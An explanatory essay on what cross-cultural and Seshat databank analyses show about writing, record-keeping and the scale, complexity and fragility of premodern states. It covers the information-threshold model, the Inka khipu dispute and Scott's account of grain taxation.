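# Writing, record-keeping and the fragility of states: what comparative historical data show, and whether they apply to AI

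## What is being measured, and in which societies

Researchers who compare record-keeping across states ask whether polities with better records grew larger, governed better or lasted longer. A polity is any independent political unit, from a self-governing village to an empire. Anthropologists since the 1960s, and a large team of historians, archaeologists and social scientists since 2011, have coded descriptions of hundreds of past societies into tables. This lets them use statistics to look for an answer instead of relying only on favourite examples.

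There are three competing interpretations of the results. The first is that a society can grow only as large as its ability to process information allows. The second is that states form first and then develop records as tools of taxation and war. The third is that a state that runs on good records may come to depend on them and become more fragile. Whether any of this applies to governments that use artificial intelligence depends first on what the data measure and which societies they cover.

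### Information technology, from tokens to land registers

Information technology here means any durable means of storing, sending or processing information. The earliest forms in the Near East were small clay counters, and seals that people pressed into wet clay to mark a jar or a storeroom. Late in the fourth millennium BCE, administrators in southern Mesopotamia began to put signs for goods and quantities on clay tablets. Most tablets in this script, known as proto-cuneiform, are accounts. Writing that could record whole sentences came later. Egypt, China and Mesoamerica invented writing independently of Mesopotamia, according to the Museo Chileno de Arte Precolombino's *Quipu* (2003).

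The Inka had no writing that scholars recognise, but specialists recorded numbers in knotted cords called khipu. Discover's *The Inka Empire Recorded Their World In Knotted Cords Called Khipu* reports that the empire held as many as 18 million people along nearly 3,000 miles of the Andes and the Pacific coast. Spanish chroniclers described the specialists recording the census, taxes and stores of dried maize and potatoes, according to a museum note on Google Arts & Culture. Some surviving khipu carry matching runs of numbers, which Smarthistory's *The Inka khipu* says may be repeat counts of the same people or goods. A dataset that recorded only whether a society had writing would put the Inka empire in the same category as a village that kept no records at all.

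Censuses and land registers complete the sequence, though they use the existing media of clay, cord or paper. A single list that covers every household or every field lets officials compare what people own and do. Scholars of the state call this quality legibility.

### Four outcomes

A polity's size, how well it governs and how long it lasts are different things. Scale means size, including a polity's population, its land area and the size of its largest town. Complexity is the number and variety of its parts, such as tiers of officials between village and ruler, specialised offices and courts.

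Scale and complexity usually rise together, but loosely. In *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity*, Hamilton, Walker and colleagues (2020) sorted 1,121 traditional societies into five levels, from peoples with no authority above the local community to states with several tiers. The typical population (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large populations) rose from about 5,200 at the lowest level to about 1.6 million at the highest. But populations varied widely within each level. At the lowest, one standard deviation either way runs from about 250 people to more than 100,000, a range that includes the typical population one level up. They concluded that larger and denser populations "are not necessarily more complex". Their figures count everyone who shared a language and culture, even if they lived under separate governments. At the lowest level, each such people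 lived in many self-governing communities, so the figures are not the sizes of states.

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting a tax, building a road or putting an army in the field. Complexity scores capture it poorly, because a coder can establish that a kingdom had judges and full-time bureaucrats without knowing how much grain those bureaucrats collected. One part of state capacity is information capacity, the ability to collect and use knowledge of people, land and wealth. If a researcher counts censuses as a sign of a capable state, the finding that capable states held censuses is circular.

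Fragility is the chance that a state fails, or loses major functions, under a given stress. Nobody observes it directly. A dynasty that lasted four centuries may have been sturdy, or it may have met no serious drought or invader.

Collapse also differs from state termination. Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of an established level of political and social complexity, as at the end of Roman rule in the West. Even there the loss was partial. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) point out in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* that Italy kept writing, texts and coins after the fall of Rome. State termination is only the end of a particular state or dynasty. The Seshat Global History Databank, the project behind that paper, treats Egypt's Thutmosid period (1550–1293 BCE) and its Ramesside period (1293–1070 BCE) as two polities, and Seshat's *Written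 Record* table marks writing as present in both. One royal house replaced another, but Egypt remained a large, literate kingdom. The change in 1293 BCE would therefore count as an ending in a study of how long states last, but it should not count as a collapse.

### How a society becomes a row of numbers

The method owes most to George Peter Murdock, an American anthropologist who put the world's ethnographies into comparable form. His Ethnographic Atlas of 1967 is still the largest collection of its kind. The version in *D-PLACE*, a public database of cultural and linguistic diversity, covers 1,291 societies. Hamilton and colleagues took their hierarchy levels from the Atlas. According to *The Exceptions and the Rules in Global Musical Diversity*, a study that matched the Atlas with recordings of song, Murdock did most of the coding himself, and all but about thirty of the descriptions he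 worked from date from the twentieth century, mostly before 1950.

Ten similar societies on a list that long may amount to only one observation, because neighbours borrow customs from each other and related peoples inherit them from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. To reduce it, Murdock and White (1969), in *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample*, started from more than 1,250 societies, grouped similar ones into 200 "sampling provinces" and usually took one well-described society from each. They dropped some provinces and split others, which left 186 societies.

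They then assigned every society one date and one place, usually the community where the best ethnographer had worked. They reasoned that two customs can depend on each other only if the same people had both at the same time. Ancient Egypt was left out because they could not assign it a single locality and date, but they included three other ancient peoples: the Babylonians at the end of Hammurabi's reign, the Hebrews at the time of the Deuteronomic code, and the Romans of the early empire.

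Most of the sample is far more recent. In Murdock and White's *D-PLACE dataset* (2025), its digital edition, 56 percent of the data points describe the years 1900 to 1950, 28 percent the nineteenth century, and only 5 percent anything before 1800. Murdock and Morrow (1970), in *Subsistence Economy and Supportive Practices*, also warned users that codes from one community may not hold for a whole society as large and varied as the Chinese or the Russians, which is a serious limit for a question about states.

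Robert Carneiro ranked 100 societies by how many of several hundred traits each had. *Measurement of Cultural Complexity* (Murdock and Provost, 1973) later graded the 186 societies on ten five-point scales instead: writing and records, fixity of residence, agriculture, urbanization, technological specialization, land transport, money, population density, political integration and social stratification. On the writing scale, a society scores 0 for no records, 1 for memory aids such as tallies, 2 for nonwritten records, 3 for true writing with little or no archive, and 4 for true writing with substantial records. The top score for political integration goes to societies with at least three administrative levels above the local community, such as a large state with provinces and districts.

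### Seshat

Murdock's samples describe each society at one moment, whereas Seshat, which began in 2011, follows fixed places over time. Its designers divided the world into ten regions and chose three Natural Geographic Areas (NGAs) in each: one where centralised polities appeared early, one where they appeared late, and one in between. *Rise of the war machines*, a study of military technology, follows the project in defining an NGA as a fixed area of roughly 100 by 100 km with natural boundaries, such as a river basin or an island. For each area, the team lists the polities that lay inside it or encompassed it, from the beginnings of farming to 1800 or 1900 CE, and records data at hundred-year intervals. A polity that existed only between two sampling dates is left out, so the data miss some of the states that failed young.

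For the 2018 analysis, Turchin and colleagues coded 51 variables and combined them into nine complexity characteristics. Three measure the size of the polity's population, territory and largest town. The other six cover hierarchical levels, government, infrastructure, information systems, texts and money. The nine scores rise together so closely that the team could summarise them with a single number. The table had 414 rows, which Turchin and colleagues call polities. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, count 285 polities and 414 data points in the same analysis, presumably because a long-lived polity can fill several rows. Evidence was missing for 3,700 of the table's cells, out of about 21,000, so the team filled them with plausible values many times over and ran the analysis on each version.

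The project first planned to have experts enter all the data, but found that asking historians to fill in hundreds of boxes was "a horrible misuse of their expertise" (Turchin 2018, *Translating Knowledge about Past Societies into Seshat Data*). Trained research assistants now work through standard texts recommended by an expert. They refer questions they can't answer quickly to the expert, and only the expert can judge that an answer is unknown in the field. The team prefers to ask for estimates of quantities, such as population, or whether something is "present" or "absent", and avoids asking anyone to rate a society's complexity from 0 to 10. A second assistant checks every data point before an analysis. Turchin concedes that codes based on older definitions sometimes remain in the data.

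In the *Written Record* table, for example, the row for Early Maravi, a polity in what is now Malawi, has the value "absent" for 1400 to 1499. The coder explains in a note that Portuguese explorers and traders wrote the earliest documents on Malawi, in the sixteenth century, and takes this to suggest that writing did not develop locally. The coder therefore inferred "absent" from the lack of earlier documents and applied it to the whole century. The row for the successor, the Northern Maravi Kingdom (1500–1621), also has "absent", even though the Portuguese were writing about the region by then, because the table covers only whether a polity kept written records itself.

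Many other rows have no note, and some codes change partway through a polity's history. Seshat's *Lists Tables And Classification* table gives the Xianbei, a confederation of steppe peoples on China's northern border, the code "absent" until 229 CE and "unknown" from 230. In 230, a leader came to power whose Chinese refugees had introduced some literacy.

The results also depend on definitions. A written record must contain at least several connected sentences, so inscriptions on tombs and rune stones do not count. Read strictly, the rule would also exclude a proto-cuneiform grain account, which has numbers and commodities but no sentences. Seshat keeps the levels of Murdock and Provost's writing scale but codes each one separately, with tallies and nonwritten records in their own columns. Its *Nonwritten Record* column gives khipu, seals and stamps as examples. The late Ottoman Empire is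 coded "present" there because, according to Seshat, its officials used seals. A "present" can therefore refer to an empire's main system of accounts or to a stamp on a document that a clerk has already written.

The Seshat databank has grown since 2018. Its public site lists general information for 542 polities and 77 variables on social complexity, and its *Data* page gives the current release as Polaris-2026. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works that treat history as a science of testable models and found that 30 percent of them engage with Seshat. Two papers that agree may therefore be two analyses of the same coded data.

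### Comparing societies, and following them through time

The older way to use such tables is cross-sectional: take many societies, each at one moment, and see whether those with more of one thing also have more of another. The anthropologist Nikolay Kradin did this with Murdock and Provost's scores in *Archaeological Criteria of Civilization* (2006). The table below regroups his counts for writing and political levels. (His appendix has the two axis labels the wrong way round, as the totals show.)

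| Records | No level above the local community | One level | Two levels | Three or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 74 |
| Memory aids | 29 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 48 |
| Nonwritten records | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Writing, little or no archive | 0 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Writing and records | 2 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 31 |

Of the 74 societies without records, 3 had three or more levels of administration, compared with 20 of the 31 with writing and records. The correlation coefficient is 0.58, where 0 means the two scores have no straight-line relation and 1 means they rise together exactly along a straight line. This is a solid association with many exceptions, and it has several possible explanations. Writing may have let rulers add levels of administration, or rulers with many levels may have needed clerks. Rich farmland may have supported both writing and administration,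 or a conqueror may have introduced both.

Kradin thinks borrowing explains some of the exceptions, because contact with empires and colonial powers had brought writing to many small societies by the time ethnographers arrived. *Criteria of Complexity in Evolution* (Kradin 2013) therefore examines 289 prehistoric cultures. All 21 with true writing had three or more levels of government above the community, but 34 of the 57 cultures with that many levels had no known records of any kind. This fits the idea that writing came to states that already existed, but it doesn't show whether writing then helped them to grow. In a comparison of Mesoamerican societies described by the Field Museum (2022), Gary Feinman and David Carballo found no clear linear relationship between a society's size and its use of writing.

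Following one place through time gives better evidence about cause, since a cause has to come before its effect, and it can also reveal patterns that a correlation hides. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with points along a wave that rises and dips from left to right. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of variables that captures as much of the variation as possible, lies along the length of the wave and accounts for 98 percent of the variation. It doesn't show that each point's height follows exactly from its position. Scale and record-keeping could likewise be closely correlated over ten thousand years while alternating in which one leads, as Shin and colleagues go on to argue in their thresholds model.

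The order in which changes appear in the data is imperfect evidence of what caused them. Readings are a century apart, so a script and a conquest separated by sixty years can appear in the same step. An NGA is also an area of land rather than a people, so its values can jump when an outside state conquers it. When Rome conquered Gaul, the polity recorded for the Paris Basin, one of the thirty NGAs, became the Roman state. Population, territory, officials and archives all increased at once, though no Gaulish kingdom had grown by keeping better records. Even where writing clearly came first, an earlier change, such as a richer harvest or a threatening neighbour, may have caused both the writing and the growth. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs a case in which record-keeping changed for reasons unrelated to the state's existing size or strength.

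## The view that information processing limits how large a society can grow

Some archaeologists think that how well a society processes information limits how large it can grow. Six people can settle a question by talking it over, but sixty will struggle if everyone has to hear everyone else, and sixty thousand can't do it. These archaeologists believe that kingdoms and empires face a version of this problem, and that officials, writing and money are ways around it. They claim that a polity with poor means of storing and sharing information will stall or break up at a size that a better-equipped polity could pass, but not that inventing a script makes a state grow.

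### Scalar stress

Gregory Johnson, an archaeologist of the early Near East, gave the argument its usual form in *Organizational structure and scalar stress* (1982), where he set out to explain why larger societies tend to be more complex. If n people have to decide something together, and each has to deal with each of the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Six people make 15 pairs and thirty make 435, so a group five times as large has 29 times as many pairs. Johnson called the strain this puts on decisions "scalar stress".

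Experiments suggest that the strain begins in quite small groups. People given an arbitrary task to do together consistently say that about five is the right number, according to *Information processing tied to emergence of hierarchy in human societies* (2022), a press release from Tsinghua University. In Johnson's own cases, from the Near East and elsewhere, the limit was about six. Beyond that, a group has to split up or reorganise.

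Suppose thirty people reorganise into six teams of five, each with a spokesperson. Each team has 10 internal pairs, which makes 60, and the six spokespeople form another 15. The total is 75 pairs instead of 435, and nobody is in a group of more than six. Adding tiers lets the structure cover many more people. If everyone above the bottom tier deals with six units below, a ruler with six tiers beneath can reach 46,656 households.

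Some of these arrangements don't need a ruler. In what Johnson called a sequential hierarchy, people reach agreement first within households, then among the households of a camp, then among camps. He offered it as an egalitarian alternative to a simultaneous hierarchy, in which some people hold a standing office above others. In both, the relevant size is the number of parties to a decision, and a household whose members have already agreed counts as one party.

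Tiers create another problem because messages have to pass through several people. If each person relays 90 percent of a message accurately, only about 53 percent is still accurate after six relays. Kohler, Bird and Wolpert (2022), in *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, recall Thucydides' account of an Athenian commander in Sicily who put a critical report in a letter because he did not want his opinion lost on the way home. Small losses hardly matter in a village, where most dealings are face to face, but they compound when one transaction depends on another.

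Records keep information fixed and let officials summarise it. Scientific American describes a set of Inka khipu, or cord records, studied by Gary Urton, in which sums recorded at one level of authority reappear in the records of the level above, through three levels. Someone at the top could read a total without questioning everyone below. Roads and couriers cut the load by making contact quicker, and money cuts it by giving strangers a common unit of value, so they don't have to work out what each thing is worth in terms of every other.

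Kohler and colleagues use the term "collective computation" for all the ways a group stores, shares and processes information to reach decisions. The term covers both roads built on a ruler's orders and the footpaths that hunter-gatherers wear between the places they visit most.

The arithmetic is good evidence that a growing society has to reorganise somehow, but weaker evidence that it needs writing, since extra tiers, better roads or more self-government for the provinces would also reduce the load. Testing whether large polities in fact needed records takes historical evidence, and before the Seshat databank existed, archaeologists had only a small number of ethnographic cases to use.

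### One dimension of complexity

Turchin and colleagues expected their 2018 analysis of 414 observations from thirty areas to show two dimensions. Size and hierarchy would vary together, because large polities need tiers to move information. The other measures (government, infrastructure, record-keeping, texts and money) might form a second dimension, reflecting how specialised people's roles had become.

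The nine complexity characteristics were all positively correlated with one another, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.88. The first principal component accounted for 77.2 percent of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed strongly to it. A polity's score on this component is therefore a fair guide to its population, its tiers of officials and its use of writing.

To check that the pattern held across regions, they left out one region at a time and fitted equations to the polities in the others. They then used those equations to predict each characteristic of the omitted polities from the other eight characteristics. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Accuracy was 0.84 for population, 0.73 for texts and 0.59 for information systems. Median accuracy by region ranged from 0.91 in North America to 0.08 in Southeast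 Asia, where they had only eight polities to predict. They suggest that some of the failures come from small societies that borrowed writing or money to deal with larger neighbours.

Turchin and colleagues conclude that the characteristics are functionally related and evolve together. One would expect this if large polities can't work without records, but also if only large polities can pay for scribes. Their remarks on Italy give some support to the first explanation, because polities there had writing, texts and coins before Rome's dramatic growth. But Rome's rivals in Italy could also write and did not acquire empires, so writing was at most one of the things that growth required.

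### The second component

Shin and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to look for an order of events. They doubted that one component was enough, however large its share of the variation. In their example of points along a wave, with x = t and y = sin(2t), the first component misses only 2 percent of the variation, but that 2 percent contains nearly all of the rise and fall. Turchin himself, writing with Andrey Korotayev, had given a related warning that correlations can mislead when population density and warfare rise and fall in turn, as predator and prey numbers do.

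The second component of the Seshat data is the weighted sum of the characteristics that captures as much as possible of the variation left unexplained by the first. It accounts for 6 percent of the total variation. The table gives the loadings, which show how strongly and in which direction each characteristic is associated with each component.

| Complexity characteristic | First component | Second component |
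|---|---|---|
| Polity population | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Polity territory | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Population of the largest town | 0.89 | −0.27 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Government | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Infrastructure | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Information system | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Texts | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Money | 0.80 | 0.28 |

On the second component, the four measures that Shin and colleagues treat as scale have negative signs, and the other five, which they treat as information processing, have positive ones. Suppose a polity rises by one standard deviation (a common unit of spread) on each of the four scale measures and stays put on the rest. Its loadings on the second component sum to −1.02. The same rise on the five information measures alone gives +1.04. If all nine rise together the two nearly cancel, leaving +0.02, while the sum on the first component is 7.92. So balanced growth carries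 a polity a long way along the first component and barely moves it on the second. (These sums are not positions on the published graph. Only their signs and relative sizes mean anything.)

The score on the second component therefore falls when scale grows faster than information processing, and rises when information processing grows faster. Writing, texts and money make up four-fifths of the positive total. The texts measure includes literature such as history, philosophy and fiction, which has little to do with counting households, so a state with excellent tax accounts but no such literature could appear poor at processing information.

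In the main step of their analysis, Shin and colleagues slid a window one unit wide along the first component, half a unit at a time, and averaged the second-component scores of the observations inside it at each position. As the window moves right, the average falls until the first component reaches about −2.5, rises until about −0.5, and then falls again.

They call the first turn the Scale Threshold. Polities mostly get bigger until they reach it, and then writing, texts and money develop faster than size. They interpret this as a sign that further growth had become difficult without these tools. They call the second turn the Information Threshold, after which size again grows faster. These claims make up the thresholds model.

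The polities near the first turn include Upper Egypt around 3600 BCE and Iceland around 1000 CE, more than a century before Icelanders wrote their laws down. Those near the second turn are Susiana, in what is now south-western Iran, around 3000 BCE, and Upper Egypt around 2100 BCE. Upper Egypt's later position fits poorly with the idea that a society crosses each threshold only once, because by 2100 BCE Egyptians had been writing for about a thousand years and had already built and lost a large unified kingdom. Shin and colleagues describe the thresholds as porous frontiers.

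### How much the curve can bear

The method itself produces some of the bending. Principal components have no overall correlation by construction, so the average on the second component cannot fall all the way from left to right, because the two would then be negatively correlated. A curve that falls in one stretch has to rise in another. But the method doesn't require two turns or determine where they come, so those features depend on the data.

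The data are thinnest in the middle, apart from the leftmost window, which holds only 12 observations. Three neighbouring windows in the middle contain 20, 21 and 22 observations, compared with 104 in the fullest window, further right. Because the windows overlap by half, most observations appear in two of them, and several may come from successive centuries of one polity. Shin and colleagues also report more variety among polities between the thresholds than anywhere else. The middle is therefore one of the least certain parts of the curve, and it is also the most important, because information processing is supposed to take the lead there.

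The last downturn may result from how the data are coded rather than from how states work. A polity's population can keep rising more or less indefinitely, but the codes for writing and money have a top value. Seshat's money scale, for example, stops at 6, for paper currency. Once a polity has reached the highest codes, further growth can only register as scale, and its second-component score must fall. Shin and colleagues suggest such saturation as a possible reason why the largest polities look so alike. When a referee asked whether the cycle would continue into the industrial age, they answered, in Nature Communications' *Reviewers' Comments*, that with the existing codes it could not, whatever happened in reality, and they declined to speculate further.

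Another referee worried that a few odd cases might produce the whole pattern, such as large American societies without writing or small societies that had borrowed it. In response, Shin and colleagues drew each area's path through time, with an arrow from each date to the next. These paths are better evidence than the window, because the window sorts polities by complexity and ignores their dates. In the Old World areas, nearly all the paths turn upwards between the thresholds. Including the odd American cases weakens the pattern. Shin and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that the main results rest on looking at the graphs. No formal test supports the statement that the upward movement is nearly universal.

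Japan's Kansai region is their most detailed example. Around 400 CE it scored −0.57 on the first component, almost exactly at the Information Threshold. By 500 it had reached 0.20, and its rulers were moving towards registering and directly controlling commoners. By 600 it had reached 1.64 and had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies taken from China. The dominant clan also greatly enlarged its territory in those two centuries, and Shin and colleagues presume that the administrative advances helped. That is possible, but scores a century apart can't show whether the registers came before the conquests.

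Only six of the thirty areas are in the Americas, and they mostly stay on the left of the graph. Cahokia, the large settlement near modern St Louis, peaked at −2.57 around 1200 CE, just short of the Scale Threshold. Shin and colleagues think scholars should ask why North American societies did not grow large enough to need writing, rather than why they did not develop it. Their favoured answer is that these societies lacked animals that could carry riders or heavy loads, which made distance harder to overcome. But the sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, the American societies that would best test the idea.

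### How large, and why there

Kohler and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, used Seshat data to find the populations of polities close to the two thresholds, −2.5 and −0.5. Near the Scale Threshold, the mean population was a little over 48,000 and the median 22,750. Near the Information Threshold, the mean was about 300,000 and the median 87,000. The large gaps between mean and median indicate that a few very populous polities raise the means. The largest towns differ much less, with a mean of 9,400 and a median of 5,400 at the first threshold and 14,000 and 7,000 at the second, so a polity whose largest town had 8,000 inhabitants could be near either one.

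They argue that writing comes after growth mainly because it is expensive. A writing system needs scribes, and in time it needs schools to train them and archives to hold their records. A polity of a few thousand people gets little in return, whereas one of fifty thousand might benefit a good deal. In this part of the model, a society has to grow before it develops records, and it needs them for further growth only once it reaches the second threshold.

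Kohler and colleagues leave open what would enforce the order. It might be competition, with rivals overtaking polities that invested in record-keeping too early or too late. Or it might be the limits of human attention and the way messages travel, in which case the same thresholds would appear even if only one society had ever existed. The second explanation is closer to Johnson's. But scalar stress gives no reason to expect a threshold at 48,000 people rather than 5,000 or 500,000. Shin and colleagues added their paragraph on scalar stress only after a referee, Peter Peregrine, recommended it.

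Laura Ellyson, an archaeologist at Washington State University, then tested Johnson's ideas on the same Seshat data. She divided the polities into three groups at the two thresholds and asked which characteristics in each group went with more levels of hierarchy. In the least complex group, the significant predictors were larger territories, larger capitals and more developed government. In the middle group, they were larger populations and a wider range of texts. In the most complex group, they were territory, the size of the capital, government and infrastructure. Kohler and colleagues call the results mixed because only the first group clearly matched the model.

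*Information processing tied to emergence of hierarchy in human societies* explains that Ellyson could not test the central claim of scalar stress because Seshat had no counts of officials at each level and no measure of how often people had disputes. Her study was not an independent check either. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos list eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them, including hers, draw on Seshat.

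### The khipu dispute

The Inka are the hardest case in the sample for this view. The Cuzco area is the only one in the Americas to pass the Information Threshold, with a score of 0.02 on the first component in 1500 CE, but its score on the second component is extremely low, at −2.26. If the codes are right, the Inka are a counterexample, because their empire of millions grew past the threshold with almost none of the tools supposedly needed to pass it.

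Steven Wernke, an archaeologist of the Andes, argues that the codes are wrong. In his paper for the journal issue that Kohler and colleagues introduced, he objects that Seshat's scheme for writing and texts assumes signs that represent the sounds of speech, while khipu cords probably do not represent sounds. He describes how the Inka moved goods and recorded information, and argues that their methods either served the same purposes as their Old World equivalents or made those equivalents unnecessary. Money, for example, was unnecessary because the Inka state did not depend on markets.

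Specialists on the cords agree with him about their importance. Salomon (2013), in *The Twisting Paths of Recall*, calls the khipu the administrative script of the Inka empire for about a century, until 1532. Milillo and Hyland, in *The Andean khipus*, treat control of information as crucial to a centralised state and the khipu as the Inka's means of achieving it. There seems to be little reason to give records on clay tablets more weight than similar records on cords.

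Recoding would only partly reconcile the Inka with the model. A generous score for khipu would raise them on the information-system measure, but the second component also rises with texts and money, and the Inka would still score low on both. Reconciling them fully requires Wernke's further point that they had no use for money, which may well be true. But if a working substitute counts as information processing, and a missing tool counts as one the society did not need, it is hard to imagine a large state that would contradict the model.

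Kohler and colleagues suggest that Cuzco crossed the Scale Threshold shortly before the Spanish arrived, and that this allowed its recording system to develop rapidly. But the Inka were extending an older technology. Milillo and Hyland trace khipu, or recording cords, to the Wari empire, around 600 to 900 CE, and Wernke notes that the Wari versions carried less information and served a smaller state. Andean people also kept using khipu long after the Inka empire fell. The Inka period makes up less than 15 percent of the time khipu were in use, according to *Keys to Mathematical Treasure Chests*, an article from the Mathematical Association of America. Khipu evidently suited small communities as well as a very large state, which seems at odds with the idea that records are worth keeping only in large societies.

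### Mesoamerica, Tripolye and Greece

Other papers in the same issue examined societies not included in the thirty areas. These papers are useful because a pattern may be a coincidence if it appears only in the data that first suggested it.

Feinman and Carballo (2022), in *Communication, Computation, and Governance*, compared thirty central places in Mesoamerica between about 1500 BCE and 1520 CE. They scored how elaborate each place's writing was on a ten-point index and correlated the scores with the size of the polity and of its largest settlement. Both correlations were positive but weak, and Tenochtitlan, the huge Aztec capital, accounted for most of their strength. The form of government mattered as much as population size. Teotihuacan, a very large city with a relatively collective government, communicated quite differently from the smaller, more autocratic Maya kingdoms, whose writing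 was highly developed. Feinman and Carballo think that scale is relevant but does not by itself determine which media people use. They also suspect that some communication took place through speeches in public places, which a coder looking for documents would miss.

In their 2020 paper, Shin and colleagues found no polity in their sample that combined small size with sophisticated information processing, and inferred that such societies cannot arise. The Maya kingdoms contradict this. Kohler and colleagues concede that the kingdoms look problematic, but suggest that because they were in constant contact, the relevant population may be that of the whole network. This is reasonable for people who shared a script and a calendar, but it changes the claim. The thresholds came from the populations of separate polities, and nobody has recalculated them for networks.

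Over the longer run, Mesoamerica fits the model better. Feinman and Carballo identify four episodes in which settlements or polities grew markedly. In each, new gathering places or new techniques for recording and calculating appeared before the growth or at about the same time. If these innovations came first, that supports the view that they make growth possible, but where they only coincided with growth, they could equally have been a response to it.

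Greece raises the same problem of units. Ian Morris, a historian of the ancient world, points out that the places that grew most in the first millennium BCE were not those with the greatest advances in science and philosophy. Athens was a fairly small state. He attributes its inventiveness to its position as a port and religious centre in a dense network of other states, and adds that new ideas often come from the edges of large polities, where governments have less control. Kohler and colleagues reply that the high population density around Athens might have strengthened the model if Seshat had included it, though they admit this is speculation.

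The Tripolye mega-sites, in present-day Ukraine and Moldova, come closest to an experiment in running large settlements without records. Between about 4100 and 3600 BCE, people built settlements of up to 15,000 inhabitants there without writing or currency. Each settlement seems to have been its own polity. Its total population was below the range for the Scale Threshold, but the settlement was larger than the typical capital of a polity at that threshold. Johannes Müller and co-workers find up to five levels of organisation within the settlements, which is the kind of nesting Johnson had in mind.

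So people could run a town of 15,000 by hierarchy alone, at least for a few centuries. It is less clear why this ended. *Tripolye 'mega-structures' were ancient community centers* (2019) describes research in which Hofmann, Müller and co-workers blame a growing centralisation of power that left the settlements unmanageable. Müller's later paper also mentions a growing mismatch among the components of complexity, a possible explanation for collapse that Shin's team had proposed.

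Kohler and colleagues add the example of Chaco Canyon, the centre of a religious and political network in the south-western United States that was largest between 1030 and 1140 CE. The network covered about 160,000 square kilometres and had no writing. Its people built roads to outlying settlements and a chain of hilltop shrines, from which they could probably signal with fires at night. Kohler and colleagues take this as evidence that growing polities come under pressure to communicate better. It supports the idea of scalar stress in general more than that of thresholds in writing and money, because Chaco's builders responded to the pressure in other ways.

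They conclude that the regional studies of Greece, the Andes, Mesoamerica and Tripolye fit the model "more or less well", but acknowledge that this judgement is loose. Placing a new society on the graph would require all nine measures, coded by Seshat's rules, and adding the society would shift the components themselves. In practice they could only compare population figures and sort the cases into those that fit well, poorly or not at all. The Maya and Greek cases fit only after a change of unit, and the Inka case only after a change of codes, so a stricter reader could fairly count three of the four as failures of the model in its original form.

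### Measuring whether growth slows

Kohler and colleagues call the thresholds model tentative and value it mainly for the questions it raises. They describe the sliding window as crude and note that sliding it along the second component instead of the first would produce a different figure. The left-hand part of the curve also depends heavily on when each area enters the databank and how complex its first recorded polity was, and these reflect the archaeological record more than how societies develop.

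If information processing limits growth, a polity without writing should grow more and more slowly as it nears the Scale Threshold, and one that adopts writing should grow faster afterwards. The most important gap in the evidence is that Shin and colleagues did not measure growth rates, and Kohler and colleagues had not attempted it either. The 2020 paper gives only an order of events, which cannot distinguish a polity held back by limited information processing from one that had no reason yet to keep accounts.

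The same measurement would help to decide between the two thresholds and a rival version, suggested by the Andean and Mesoamerican studies, in which societies are always close to the limit of what their information systems can handle. If the rival version is right, growth should slow before every major advance in record-keeping and speed up after it. Century-long gaps between data points would make either pattern hard to detect.

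The *Supplementary Information for "Scale and Information-Processing Thresholds in Holocene Social Evolution"* summarises an earlier study by Turchin that gives some evidence on timing. He used each polity's characteristics in one century to predict its information system in the next. The best predictor was the quality of the existing information system, followed by the record-keeping of societies with related languages, the sophistication of money, and population size, all with positive effects. Large populations tended to have better records a century later, which agrees with the first half of the thresholds model, in which scale comes first. Testing the second half would require a regression that uses information systems to predict later growth, and neither of the two lagged regressions in the supplement does this.

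## The view that records follow from taxation, farming and war

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) ran a regression of that kind in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. Farming and military technology reliably predicted how much a polity would grow over the next century, but record-keeping did not. The result fits an older theory of the state, in which rulers find ways to tax farmers and defeat neighbours, and their officials then take up writing to count the taxes. If that theory is right, large states have good records mainly because they want accounts and can pay for clerks.

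### Grain and the tax collector

The best-known version of this account is in *Against the Grain* (2017) by James Scott, a political scientist at Yale. Scott argues that grain suits tax collectors, who have to find a crop, know when it will be ripe and carry some of it away. Wheat, barley, millet, rice and maize stand above ground in fixed fields, ripen at a predictable time and keep well, so officials who come after the harvest can see how much there is and take a share. Roots and tubers are harder to tax because they are hidden in the soil, have no fixed harvest date and store badly, and a farmer can leave them in the ground until the officials have gone.

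Scott points out that the earliest states all depended on grain: wheat and barley in Mesopotamia, Egypt and the Indus Valley, millet and then rice along the Yellow River, and maize in the Americas. Whether a crop can be stored seems to matter more than what kind of plant it is. The Inka filled storehouses with potatoes as well as maize, but they freeze-dried the potatoes first.

Scott thinks taxation came first and created the need for written records. A ruler who takes a share from thousands of households has to know who owes what and who has paid, and Scott doubts that an early state could have survived without written tax records. He quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who thought writing "necessary for the centralized, stratified state to reproduce itself".

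Scott also does not think that the records served everyone. According to Opie and Atkinson, in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, he regarded the first states as, in effect, protection rackets that forced people to grow grain and spent the proceeds on further exploitation. This view differs sharply from the idea that officials and scribes solved a coordination problem for a growing community.

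The book offers a mechanism and a set of cases but no statistical test. In *Response*, a reply to ten scholars who had commented on the book, Scott (2019) jokes that archaeologists might resent a "rank amateur" in their field. Economists and anthropologists carried out the statistical tests.

### Storage or surplus

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) disputes the usual account of how states began, in which farming first produced more food than farmers needed and the surplus then fed rulers, soldiers and clerks. Before modern times, extra food usually led to population growth, which used up the surplus. Hunter-gatherers also became more productive over thousands of years, and their numbers grew, but they did not come to be ruled by kings.

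Suppose instead that a village grows just enough wheat to live on. The wheat has to be harvested within a few weeks and stored for the year, so a tax collector can take part of it even though there is no surplus. Some people then starve or leave. The remaining farmers have more land each and produce more per head. The population settles at a level where they can feed both themselves and the tax collector, so taxation has created the surplus.

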